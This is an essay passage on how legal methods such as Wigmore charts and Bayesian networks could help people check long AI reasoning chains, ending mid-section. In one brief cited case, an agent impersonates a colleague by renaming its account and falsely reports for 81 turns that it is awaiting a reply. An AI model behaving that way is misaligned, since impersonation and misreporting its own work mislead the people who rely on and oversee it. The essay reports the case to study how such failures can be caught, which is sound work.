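# Charting evidence to check long AI reasoning: what legal methods offer

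## Long AI reasoning chains and why they are hard to check

Before an AI model answers a hard question, it usually writes out a reasoning chain, the intermediate steps that lead from the question and its sources to the answer. People deciding whether to rely on the answer can read the chain and look for mistakes. Courts do a similar job when a judge or jury takes a mass of testimony, documents and physical traces and works out, through many small inferences, whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges. Over the past century or so, lawyers and statisticians have developed diagrams and calculations for this job, and people who check AI reasoning might be able to borrow them.

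Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, describe reasoning in language models as multi-step generation that combines different pieces of knowledge to reach a new conclusion. Reasoning is multi-hop when the conclusion rests on intermediate conclusions, each drawn from different facts or sources. Suppose a company asks an AI model whether its insurance covered a warehouse fire. The fire brigade's log dates the fire to 3 March. The policy ran out on 28 February, but an email from the broker mentions a renewal. The model concludes from the policy and the email that cover continued into March. It then concludes from this and the log that the insurer must pay. No single document contains the answer, and if the renewal was for a different building, the first conclusion is wrong and the second loses its support.

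A chain of two hops is easy to follow. The work of agents is harder to follow because these AI models can use tools, such as search engines and code, and act over many rounds. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examines one such run. The agent had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. It made 554 tool calls and started helper agents 79 times. The main agent and its helpers produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and 89% came from the helpers. At the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens, that is nearly ten million words. Agents on tasks of this kind may run for days or weeks.

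Most chains are far shorter. In the benchmark runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers, chains averaged between 10 and 33 steps depending on the benchmark, with a maximum of 200. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent at about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. The hours assigned to a task are also a poor guide to the length of a chain. OpenAI says that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but that figure doesn't show how many steps the agents took. The time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, also describe the task. They measure how long a human expert would need,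 and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

### How errors add up

Suppose a chain has N steps, its answer is right only if every step is right, and each step fails independently with probability ε. The whole chain then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula and gives an upper bound of e^(−εN), so a chain becomes unreliable once the number of steps times the error rate gets near one.

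| Each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can come close to predicting how often a model gets every step right. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models assessed clinical trials for bias with a questionnaire in which ten questions depend on earlier answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro respected each dependency 98.88% of the time, which predicts that it would respect all ten in 89.35% of trials. The observed figure was 88.99%. A weaker model, Qwen3 32B, respected all ten in 8.80% of trials, compared with a predicted 11.90%. These figures measure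 only consistency with the questionnaire's rules, and a consistent set of answers can still be wrong.

For most long chains the formula is too gloomy, because agents go back over their work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a check after every step with four quantities: the share c of wrong steps that the check flags, the share r of those that the agent then repairs, the share f of right steps that the check flags by mistake, and the share b of those false alarms that lead the agent to spoil a right step. A step that starts out right with probability p ends up right with probability

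p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Suppose, for illustration, that a check flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. An agent then fixes 80% of the wrong steps that were flagged, but introduces errors into 10% of the correct ones that were flagged. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance that a ten-step chain is entirely correct rises from 60% to 79%. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance for a hundred-step chain rises only from 37% to 42%. In the second case, so few steps are wrong at the start that the newly introduced errors cancel about three quarters of the gain from repairs.

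Many steps are also unnecessary. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) collected runs, averaging 55.1 steps, in which agents operated a computer. Human annotators judged that 59.8% of the steps moved some part of the task forward. An error in a step that did not may be harmless.

Shared causes of error are the bigger worry. If they make errors cluster, the chance of a flawless chain goes up for a given error rate per step, because more chains escape errors entirely. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limits that hold without assuming independence. For 20 steps that are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is between 80% and 99%, and for 100 steps it is between 0% and 99%. But clustering can make a second review less useful. Two reviewers who each miss a fifth of the errors will both miss 4% of them if their blind spots are unrelated, and 20% if their blind spots are the same. *Complex Problem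 Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this weakness in schemes where several agents check one another. The steps of a single chain can also share a mistake. If an agent leaves out a filter when it builds a table and every later step uses the table, the results will be wrong but agree with one another, and a reader can easily take that agreement for confirmation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this kind of shared mistake history error accumulation.

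Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, conclude that assuming independent errors gives a useful baseline but no more. Real runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. In one simulated vending business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course, and few of those recovered. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can finish mainly to better reliability and error recovery, but that most agents still have little ability to notice and undo a wrong intermediate result deep in a run. The table above is therefore a reason to check long chains, but a poor estimate of how likely any particular chain is to fail.

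### What the checker has to find out

A person who checks a chain has three questions to answer: what supports what, how strongly, and what is missing.

The first is hard because a chain runs in the order the model wrote it, which may not be the order in which one claim supports another. Pang and colleagues call such chains verbose and poorly organized, and consider it impractical to ask users to read them in full. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false support that is hard to spot. An agent had to get a repository's location from a colleague named Alex Turner over a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looks sensible by itself, and only someone who traces it back to the message and checks who received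 it will see that the report has no basis.

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research-style questions. The original error typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. Comparing its annotations with human labels on 88 of the runs is only a partial check, because the human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, not the earliest one. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often contrary evidence appears in successful ones. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, a checker could catch many failures using material already in the record.

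A reasoning chain can also omit how strong its evidence is. In the insurance example, a broker's passing remark about a renewal is weaker evidence than a signed renewal certificate, but the chain can say "the policy was renewed" in either case. The reader then has to check the source to find out how well it supports the claim.

The record may lack a document, such as one showing whether the company paid the premium, or it may omit a choice that the agent made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that dropping incomplete records changes the population that an analysis describes, and that an unstated rule for scoring unanswered questions can reverse a ranking of AI models. The evidence for such choices is scattered across messages, tool results and files. Sometimes the reasoning itself is unavailable. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin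 and North, 2026), OpenAI's hosted interface shows summaries instead of the reasoning text, while several Chinese models expose the text. Even a complete text may be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasoning does not reflect what produced the answer.

Pilditch and colleagues observe that the time reviewers have for this work cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. Anthropic found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggests as one explanation that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Using another AI model as the checker only partly solves the problem, because in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), AI checkers generally had more trouble locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

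### Why a trial is a useful comparison, and where it fails

A verdict, like the conclusion of a long AI reasoning chain, depends on several linked inferences. A witness saw a man in a red coat near the shop, and the defendant owns a red coat, so perhaps the defendant was there, and so perhaps he had the opportunity to commit the burglary. To decide whether that is enough, a court has to ask what supports what, how strongly, and what is missing. Someone checking an AI chain has to ask the same three questions. They also appear in a list of the choices involved in modelling a case, which the legal philosopher Anne Ruth Mackor quotes in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (2025). After formulating the hypotheses, the modeller selects findings and works out how they depend on one another, estimates probabilities, and considers whether further findings could matter.

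Checking an AI chain differs from a trial in two ways. In a trial, a defence lawyer looks for gaps in the prosecution's case and brings up whatever it left out. An AI chain normally has no such opponent, and Wang and colleagues' finding about unused contrary evidence suggests that this can be a problem. Lawyers can also cross-examine witnesses. A checker can put follow-up questions to an AI model, but the reply is newly generated text, and the model may have no reliable access to how it produced the earlier step. A method that works in court partly because two sides argue over it may therefore help a lone reader less.

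### Odds and Bayes' rule

To say how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, statisticians use odds. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

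prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds,

where the prior odds are those before the evidence and the posterior odds those after it.

The step-by-step check described above flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong. Before the check flags a step, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 99. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, so it raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. The flag is evidence of an error, but the step is still probably right. A second flag from an independent checker of the same quality would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to about 72%. If the second checker always agrees with the first, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at about 14%.

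Forensic experts often supply only the likelihood ratio. In Mackor's example, the Netherlands Forensic Institute might report that the findings on a shoe print are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made it than if a similar shoe did. That phrase stands for a ratio between 100 and 10,000. The institute leaves the prior odds to the court because its experts do not know the rest of the case. The court must also judge the strength of evidence for which no expert has a ratio, and then combine everything.

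### The positions

People disagree about how to analyse the evidence in a case, and the same disagreement applies to AI reasoning chains. Some would chart every inference without assigning probabilities and leave the weighing to human judgement. They might use a Wigmore chart, which links a numbered list of propositions to the point to be proved. Others would use software to calculate how the evidence changes belief, usually from a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. A third group accepts likelihood ratios for single traces, such as a shoe print, but rejects a calculation that covers the whole case. Mackor reports that several Dutch courts have declined to rely on such whole-case calculations by experts. A fourth group would use a chart or a network only as a double check. Mackor suggests that judges could first assess the evidence in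 the ordinary way, then compare their result with a Bayesian analysis and look for a mistake in either if the two differ greatly.

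## The case for charting evidence without numbers

John Henry Wigmore, a law professor and dean at Northwestern University, was the leading American scholar of evidence law in the twentieth century. He thought his colleagues had plenty of rules about which evidence a jury may hear, but almost nothing on the more important question of how a jury should get from the evidence to a verdict. In 1913 he published an article and a textbook of over 1,000 pages on that question. Both centred on a way of diagramming arguments about facts, which he called the chart method.

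Wigmore began with the premise that people can compare only a few ideas at a time, while a trial may involve hundreds of pieces of evidence. Roberts and Aitken quote his remedy in *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (2014), a guide for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. The analyst reduces each group of related details to a single idea, then groups and reduces those ideas in turn, until few enough remain to compare at once. Hardly anyone can do this in their head, so the analyst writes the details down and draws how they bear on one another. Wigmore wanted the drawing to show why a mass of evidence persuades someone, and how their conclusion would change if part of the evidence had been different. A person checking an AI reasoning chain similarly wants to know which later steps would still hold if a particular log entry were wrong.

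The modern version of the method comes mainly from the lawyers Terence Anderson and William Twining and from David Schum, who studied inference in engineering and intelligence work. In *The chart method*, a chapter of their 2005 textbook *Analysis of Evidence*, they ask the analyst to write every step of an argument as a simple proposition and to chart how all the propositions relate. Each relevant proposition either supports the final conclusion or counts against it. The analyst also has to build the strongest argument for each side and combine the two in one structure. An AI's chain of reasoning has no opponent to argue against it, so whoever charts it has to make the opposing case too.

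### The beliefs that hold a step together

Most steps from evidence to conclusion rely on a generalization, a background belief about how the world usually works. People rarely state these beliefs, and a major argument for charting is that it makes them do so.

In an example from Roberts and Aitken, a woman who is asked the time looks at her wrist and answers "half past one". They list eleven propositions needed to get from her answer to the conclusion that it was half past one, and warn that the list is incomplete. She has to believe what she says, be wearing a watch, be able to read it, and have read it correctly this time, and the watch has to be right. One generalization in the list is that people who look at their wrist when someone asks the time are almost certainly consulting a watch. This would have been wrong when people carried pocket watches, and phones are making it less reliable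 again, yet it seems too obvious to write down. Three of the propositions have no direct support in the story, and the argument fails if any one of them is false: that she can tell the time, that nothing distracted her, and that the watch was working and set correctly.

Stating a generalization in the form an argument needs can also show that it is weaker than it seemed. For example, "People who run away from the police often have something to hide" supports only the conclusion that a particular runner might have something to hide, because of the word "often". Even that conclusion loses most of its support if he grew up in a country where the police extort money from innocent people. Such inferences are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them even though none of the original evidence was false.

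### Charting an AI agent's conclusion

Nobody appears to have published a test of a Wigmore chart on an AI reasoning chain, so the following case is invented. The checkout of an online shop stops working one afternoon. An AI agent investigates and concludes that a configuration change at 14:02 caused the outage. It cites an entry in the deployment log, which lists changes to the shop's software, and says two monitoring reports confirm that checkouts began to fail at 14:05. The next morning an engineer has to decide whether to accept this conclusion and close the investigation. She follows the seven steps that Anderson, Schum and Twining recommend and that Roberts and Aitken explain in their guide.

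The engineer begins with her standpoint: who she is, what stage the inquiry has reached, what information she can get, and what she wants to achieve. A detective looking for leads early in a case would chart the same evidence differently from an appeal judge deciding whether a conviction is safe. The engineer has the log, the reports and access to the systems, and she wants to find the true cause of the outage so that it doesn't happen again. If she had been working during the outage, she would only have needed to know whether reversing the change was worth trying, and much weaker evidence would have been enough.

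Next she writes down the ultimate probandum, the proposition she finally wants to prove or disprove. The wording needs care because similar statements can call for different evidence. Roberts and Aitken point out that "A murdered V" may be true even though a court ought to acquit A, for example because the police obtained a truthful confession by torture. The engineer settles on "The configuration change caused the outage" rather than "The change made the outage worse", which would have required a different inquiry.

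The third step is to break the ultimate probandum into penultimate probanda, the conditions that must all hold for it to be true. For murder, the guide lists four: V is dead, A caused the death, A did so intentionally, and A had no lawful justification or excuse. The law states what has to be proved, which Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, calls a luxury, because he knows of no other field with anything comparable. The engineer has to choose her own conditions. She decides on three: the change took effect before the outage began, it could have made checkouts fail, and nothing else accounts for the outage. If she forgets a condition, later steps may not reveal the omission. This makes charting an AI chain harder than charting a criminal charge, at least at the top of the chart.

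She then states the main theories of the case, short accounts of what happened that help her choose which evidence to look at. Without them she would have too many combinations of evidence to consider. Roberts and Aitken quote Schum's calculation that 50 items can form more than 10^15 combinations of two or more. Anderson, Schum and Twining advise lawyers to work out the strongest theory for each side and concentrate on those. The agent's theory is that the change broke the checkout. The strongest opposing theory the engineer can think of is that the checkout was already failing when the change took effect, so the exact times matter a great deal.

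The fifth and sixth steps are to record the evidence and to produce the two documents that make up a Wigmore chart, the key list and the drawing. The key list numbers every proposition. In practice the analyst works on both at once, because an arrow that doesn't quite make sense usually means that a proposition is missing or badly worded. The engineer's key list looks like this, with G marking a generalization:

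| No. | Proposition | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The configuration change caused the outage | 2, 3 and 4 together |
| 2 | The change took effect before the outage began | 5 and 8 together |
| 3 | The change was able to make checkouts fail | 5, 8 and 14G |
| 4 | Nothing else accounts for the outage | 5, 8 and 14G |
| 5 | The change took effect at 14:02 | 6 and 7G |
| 6 | The deployment log has an entry for the change at 14:02 | The log |
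| 7G | Changes usually take effect at the time shown in the log | General belief |
| 8 | Checkouts began to fail at 14:05 | 9 and 10G |
| 9 | The sensor registered the first failed checkout at 14:05 | 11 and 12, each with 13G |
| 10G | Sensors usually register failures promptly and with the right time | General belief |
| 11 | The dashboard report puts the first failure at 14:05 | The report |
| 12 | The alert report puts the first failure at 14:05 | The report |
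| 13G | Monitoring reports usually copy sensor readings correctly | General belief |
| 14G | A failure that begins minutes after a change is rarely a coincidence | General belief |

In the drawing, each number is in a circle, with 1 at the top and 2, 3 and 4 in a row beneath it. Arrows point upwards from evidence to conclusion. On the left, arrows lead from the log entry (6) and its generalization to the time of the change (5). On the right, arrows from the two reports (11 and 12) meet at the sensor reading (9), and one arrow continues to the time of the first failure (8). From 5 and 8, arrows lead to all three conditions under the ultimate probandum.

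The last step is to check and tidy the chart. Each link should make sense with "because" when read downwards and with "therefore" when read upwards. If a link makes sense only with "and then", the analyst has drawn a sequence of events instead of an inference, which Roberts and Aitken describe as a common confusion. This mistake is easy to make with AI chains, which often list the agent's actions in order. The analyst also checks that every line ends in evidence, a generalization or an openly marked assumption, so that no conclusion is left "floating in mid-air", as the guide puts it, with nothing beneath it.

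### What the prose hid

The agent wrote that two monitoring reports confirm the time of the first failure. The chart shows that both rely on the same sensor, so they aren't separate sources. The second report protects against a copying mistake in the first, but if the sensor is wrong, both reports will repeat the error.

The engineer found this because she had to keep asking what each proposition rested on, which led her to look up where the two reports got their times. If she had stopped at the reports, she would have drawn two separate lines up to 8, and her chart would have shown corroboration that did not exist.

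The chart also shows that the whole conclusion depends on the time of the first failure, which looks like a confirming detail in the agent's prose. If the sensor's clock runs five minutes fast, the first failure happened at 14:00, two minutes before the change, so 2 is false. Because the failure didn't follow the change, 14G doesn't apply, and 3 and 4 lose their support as well.

A third weakness is that the agent cited nothing about what the change did or what else was happening at the time. It concluded that the change caused the outage because the change came first, and so relied on 14G, which it never stated. Whether 14G is a good generalization depends on how often the shop changes its configuration. A failure three minutes after a change is suspicious if engineers make about one change a month, but it is very weak evidence if they make one every ten minutes, because almost any outage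 will then begin minutes after a change.

This gives the engineer three things to look up: which setting changed, whether the sensor's clock matches the servers' own error logs, and what else went wrong around 14:00. It doesn't show that the agent was wrong, and a careful engineer might have thought of all three without a chart. The defenders claim that people overlook such things when an argument is long and reads smoothly, and that writing out each link makes them less likely to do so.

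### Four moves and the use of objections

Wigmore thought that every dispute about facts combines four kinds of move. One side makes an assertion, here that the change caused the outage. The other side can offer an explanation, which accepts a fact but takes away its significance. For example, it can agree that the log has an entry for 14:02 but say that this is when somebody submitted the change, and that the servers loaded it an hour later. It can make a denial, such as that the failures did not begin after the change. Or it can bring in new facts to support a rival account, such as a fault at the company that processes the shop's payments. Modern charts usually draw the assertion and its support vertically and the opponent's answers as horizontal branches, so a reader can see which steps the opponent has challenged.

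For Wigmore these answers were the main way to test an inference. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) notes that Wigmore mostly kept generalizations off his charts, although his successors made them central to theirs. Wigmore argued that lawyers seldom state generalizations in court, and that stating one merely moves the doubt from the step to the generalization. Goodwin defends him with an example adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which a man has blood on his cloak and the inference is that he was involved in a stabbing. The generalization would be that people with bloody cloaks have usually been involved in a stabbing, which few people have the experience to judge and which is probably false. It is more useful to ask how else the blood could have got there, because the inference gets stronger as it survives more objections. Perhaps the man sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour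 testifies that he is an atheist who never sacrifices. Perhaps he had a nosebleed, but a doctor examined his nose and found it sound.

The outage suggests that both approaches are useful. The engineer can't easily put a value on 14G, but she can look up whether the payment company had a fault at 14:00. She might never have thought to ask how often the configuration changes, though, if she hadn't written 14G down. Generalizations show what a step assumes, and objections give the checker something definite to investigate.

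In Goodwin's experience, the chart also works well when the alternative to "X did it" is simply "X did not do it", but less well when the alternative is a complete rival story, such as "Y did it and framed X", because the charter has to attach the same story to every piece of evidence separately. Suppose a network switch began to fail at 14:00. It broke the checkout and delayed the sensor's readings by five minutes, and an engineer who noticed the first failures changed the configuration at 14:02 to try to fix them. This one story explains the log entry, both reports and the closeness of the times. On the chart it would appear as several unrelated objections, each a little far-fetched, and a reader could miss how well they fit together. AI chains that diagnose a fault or explain a result will often face rivals like this, so the weakness is serious.

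### Why the chart leaves out strength

Wigmore tried to record how strong each inference was. He doubled an arrowhead to mark a strong inference, put a question mark beside a weak one, and had further marks for belief, doubt and disbelief. Roberts and Aitken count 22 symbols for these judgements and say that users can drop all of them for most purposes. The symbols took time to learn and discouraged many people from using the method at all. They also recorded only Wigmore's impressions, with no common scale and no rule for combining them, so there was no way to work out the overall strength of two "strong" steps followed by a "doubtful" one. Once an impression is on the chart, people may also start to treat it as an established fact and stop reconsidering it. Around ten symbols are enough for most modern charts.

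The drawback is that the chart gives only the structure of an argument. It shows what an inference needs, but the analyst still has to decide whether to believe it. Five lines of support for a conclusion are not necessarily stronger than one, since one reliable eyewitness can outweigh five dubious alibis. The engineer's chart shows that everything depends on the sensor's clock, but not how likely the clock is to be wrong. Of the three questions a checker has to answer, the chart addresses what supports what and helps with what is missing, but it does little to show how strong the support is.

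Wigmore accepted this. He wrote that the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be", because logicians had not discovered any laws for weighing a mixed mass of evidence. In the passages Goodwin quotes, he argues that seeing how one actually reasons from each fact to the conclusion is still an advance. Someone who has tested every fact separately and written down the result has at least taken every precaution to reach a rational belief. Roberts and Aitken add that critics often expect too much of the method. A chart is worthwhile if it only improves on intuition and storytelling, which most people use instead.

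They give a similar answer to the complaint that charting takes too long. A chart of a whole case can take days or weeks, and Goodwin received one with 613 numbered propositions, but an analyst can choose to chart only the steps that matter most. Roberts and Aitken say that 20 or 30 propositions are enough to make real progress, while a fairly complete analysis of a decided case takes 250 to 300. They also say that most law graduates learn the basics in ten to twelve hours of teaching.

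This reply is only partly convincing for long AI runs. Nobody is going to chart all 554 tool calls of the agent that wrote a machine-learning paper, so a checker would have to pick the crucial steps first. To pick them well, the checker already needs some idea of where the argument is weak. Working down from the final answer helps, because it leaves out steps the answer doesn't depend on. But support that looks solid near the top of the chart may still rest on an early mistake, and finding it means following the chain of support all the way down.

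There is also little evidence that charting beats unaided judgement. Roberts and Aitken acknowledge that there are no systematic studies of how practising lawyers use the method, and their case rests mainly on logic and on the experience of people who teach it. Leclerc, Vergès and Vial tried a simplified version with French judges, whose reactions were mixed (*Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, 2022).

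### Neglect and revival

For most of the twentieth century, lawyers ignored the chart method. Wigmore's treatise on the rules of evidence made him famous, but his work on proof sank, in Twining's phrase, like a "lead balloon". According to Goodwin, the tree diagrams in today's logic textbooks come from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who invented them independently in 1950. They are closely related to argument maps, which show claims joined by links of support and objection. Researchers have since tried argument maps on the output of AI models. A simple argument map can look much like a Wigmore chart, but it need not trace every line down to a piece of evidence or state the generalizations, so results for one may not hold for the other.

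Schum came across Wigmore's book in a library basement in the late 1960s. He was studying how people draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, and Wigmore had already answered many of his questions. In the 1980s he brought the ideas to intelligence analysts, who also work with large amounts of unreliable and conflicting information. His book for them, *Evidence and Inference for the Intelligence Analyst*, reached legal scholars too, partly through a review, *Webs of Things in the Mind* (Tillers, 1989). Twining and Anderson meanwhile taught the method to law students in London and Miami, and published a textbook with simpler symbols in 1991. *Theorising Evidence Law* (Roberts, 2023) describes the new evidence scholarship of the 1980s as partly a rediscovery of older texts, including Wigmore's two works of 1913.

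The revival took place mostly in universities. By Twining's estimate, at least 1,500 people had completed courses in the method by 2014, and most of them had gone into legal practice. Yet Roberts and Aitken could point to few if any committed users among practitioners, and Leclerc and colleagues found no sign that judges, for whom Wigmore had intended the charts, ever relied on them. Nearly all the published examples concern cases that courts had already decided, including the trials of Arthur Allan Thomas in New Zealand and Jean-Baptiste Gatete at the international tribunal for Rwanda. These examples show that people can chart a real case, but not that a chart would have led the court to a better decision.

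The largest of these projects concerns Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard, Alessandro Berardelli, during a robbery. The state executed them in 1927, and people still argue about whether they were guilty. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane published their analysis of the case in 1996, which Schum summarizes in his later paper. They collected 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 that emerged later. The prosecution had to prove that Berardelli was killed, that it happened during a robbery of the payroll he was carrying, and that Sacco, with Vanzetti's help, intentionally shot him. The defence contested only the last of these. The finished chart had 28 sections, each covering one issue or line of argument.

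Only 164 of the 395 items bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the strength of other evidence. One of the prosecution's best witnesses, Peiser, worked in a shoe factory above the street where the shooting took place. He said he heard shots and saw a man from a window, whom he later identified as Sacco. A colleague, Constantino, testified that Peiser and several others dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. This matters because a man under a workbench can't see the street, even though Constantino said nothing about who shot Berardelli. Kadane and Schum drew his testimony as pointing at the link between Peiser's testimony and Sacco's presence. In the outage case, a maintenance record for the sensor's clock would belong in the same position, but the agent's prose included no such evidence. If the proportions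 in the Sacco case are typical, a chain that cites only direct evidence leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

Kadane and Schum also had to deal with testimony that partly overlapped. Another prosecution witness, Wade, would say only that a man at the scene looked like Sacco. If Peiser was right that Sacco was there, Wade's testimony adds nothing, because a man who looked like Sacco was then certainly there. It has value only to the extent that Peiser may have been wrong. Wade is still more useful than the second monitoring report, because he saw the street himself and could be right where Peiser was mistaken, whereas a sensor failure would undermine both reports. A chart can show that Peiser's and Wade's testimony overlaps. To work out how much Wade's testimony still added, Kadane and Schum had to assign probabilities to each witness's reliability and calculate a likelihood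 ratio.

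## The case for calculating with a Bayesian network

Advocates of calculation think that the problem Kadane and Schum had with overlapping testimony comes up in almost any case with more than a few pieces of evidence, and that people solve it badly in their heads. The computer scientists Norman Fenton and Martin Neil and the psychologist David Lagnado are among the most prominent advocates. They leave it to people to judge how reliable a witness is and which pieces of evidence depend on one another. But once somebody has written those judgements down as numbers, working out what they jointly imply is arithmetic, which a Bayesian network does correctly.

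### Mistakes in combining evidence

In the 1960s a Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after a prosecutor argued that hardly any other couple could fit the witnesses' description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts that he asked a mathematician to assume probabilities for six features, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a moustache (1 in 4). Multiplying them gives 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had a reliable source for the six figures, and multiplying them is correct only if the features are independent, but beards and moustaches tend to go together. If nine in ten bearded men have a moustache, the factor for the moustache should be 9/10 instead of 1/4, which raises the product to about 1 in 3.3 million.

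Even a correct product would only have been the probability that a randomly chosen couple fits the description, which a jury can easily mistake for the probability that the Collinses were innocent. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) illustrates it with a crime on an island, where DNA from the scene matches a man named Fred. One person in 100 has this partial DNA profile and 1,000 other people live on the island, so about ten of them should also match. If nothing else points to Fred, the chance that the DNA came from somebody else is 10 in 11, not the 1 in 100 that someone committing the fallacy would give.

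Psychologists have found many such errors. According to the research summary in *Individuals vs. BARD*, a paper on software that helps groups reason with Bayesian networks, people make more mistakes as the evidence gets more complex and the argument gets longer. They often give too little weight to new evidence or to the prior, and they have surprising difficulty with evidence that depends on other evidence. They also struggle with explaining away, where learning that one cause was present makes another less likely. In the experiments in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians*, people changed their minds in the right direction but often by the wrong amount, partly because they treated two competing hypotheses as though exactly one of them had to be true.

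The legal scholar Christian Dahlman recommends Bayesian thinking as a guard against that false dichotomy, against neglecting dependence, and against forgetting how often evidence fails to turn up even when the hypothesis is true. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, agrees but argues against the network that Fenton's group built for a whole murder case.

Findings like these show that people combine evidence badly, but not that a network would help. A network helps only if people are better at drawing it and filling in its numbers than at judging the case directly.

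### What a network consists of

A Bayesian network has a variable for each thing that someone is uncertain about, such as whether a suspect left fingerprints at the scene. Every variable has two or more possible states, exactly one of which is true. An arrow from A to B means that B depends directly on A, and A is called a parent of B. Following the arrows can never lead back to the starting variable. Each variable also has a probability table. If the variable has no parents, the table gives the prior probability of each state. Otherwise, it gives the probability of each state for every combination of the parents' states.

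Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, in *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, give an example with three variables. A person called X may have left fingerprints at a crime scene (prior probability 0.2), the laboratory may have mixed up its samples (0.001), and the laboratory may report a match with X. Arrows run from the fingerprints and the mix-up to the match, whose table looks like this:

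| Probability of a reported match | X left fingerprints | X left none |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory mixed up the samples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| There was no mix-up | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With these tables one can work out the joint probability of any complete state of affairs, meaning one that specifies a state for every variable. It is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

P(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ | parents of A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | parents of Aₙ).

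For example, the probability that X left fingerprints, that there was no mix-up and that the laboratory reports a match is 0.2 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.1996. The software adds up the joint probabilities of all the scenarios that include a match, which comes to 0.2004. Scenarios in which X left fingerprints account for 0.1996 of this total, so a match raises the probability that X left them from 20% to 99.6%. If an auditor then discovers that the laboratory mixed up the samples, the probability falls back to 20%, because after a mix-up a match is just as likely whether or not X left fingerprints. This is explaining away, and the network produces it without any special instruction.

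The arrows a modeller leaves out matter as much as the ones they draw. If two variables aren't connected, either directly or through other variables, then learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other in the network. For instance, the fingerprint network treats a mix-up as equally likely whether or not X left prints. If that is false, multiplying the probabilities is wrong for the same reason as in the Collins case.

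A Bayesian network can look like an upside-down Wigmore chart. The arrows on a chart run from the evidence up to the conclusion, but in a network they usually run from the hypothesis to the evidence because, as Roberts and Aitken explain, the network's tables state how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Calculations can still run in either direction. An arrow in a network also needs numbers, whereas an arrow on a chart means only that one proposition tends to support or undermine another.

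Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible combinations, so 30 variables give more than a billion. Nobody can add these up by hand, and until the late 1980s computers had no efficient way to do it either. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, recall that in 1991 Edwards, an enthusiast, declared the new technology ready for trial lawyers and expected its use to become routine within two or three years. It did not, which they attribute partly to the lack of any systematic way to build a network for a legal case.

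### Two reports from one sensor

The engineer's chart of the outage showed that the agent's two monitoring reports relied on the same sensor. A network can show how much this matters. It needs four variables: whether the configuration change caused the outage (C), whether the sensor registered the first failure minutes after the change (S), and whether each report gives that time (R₁ and R₂). Arrows run from C to S and from S to each report.

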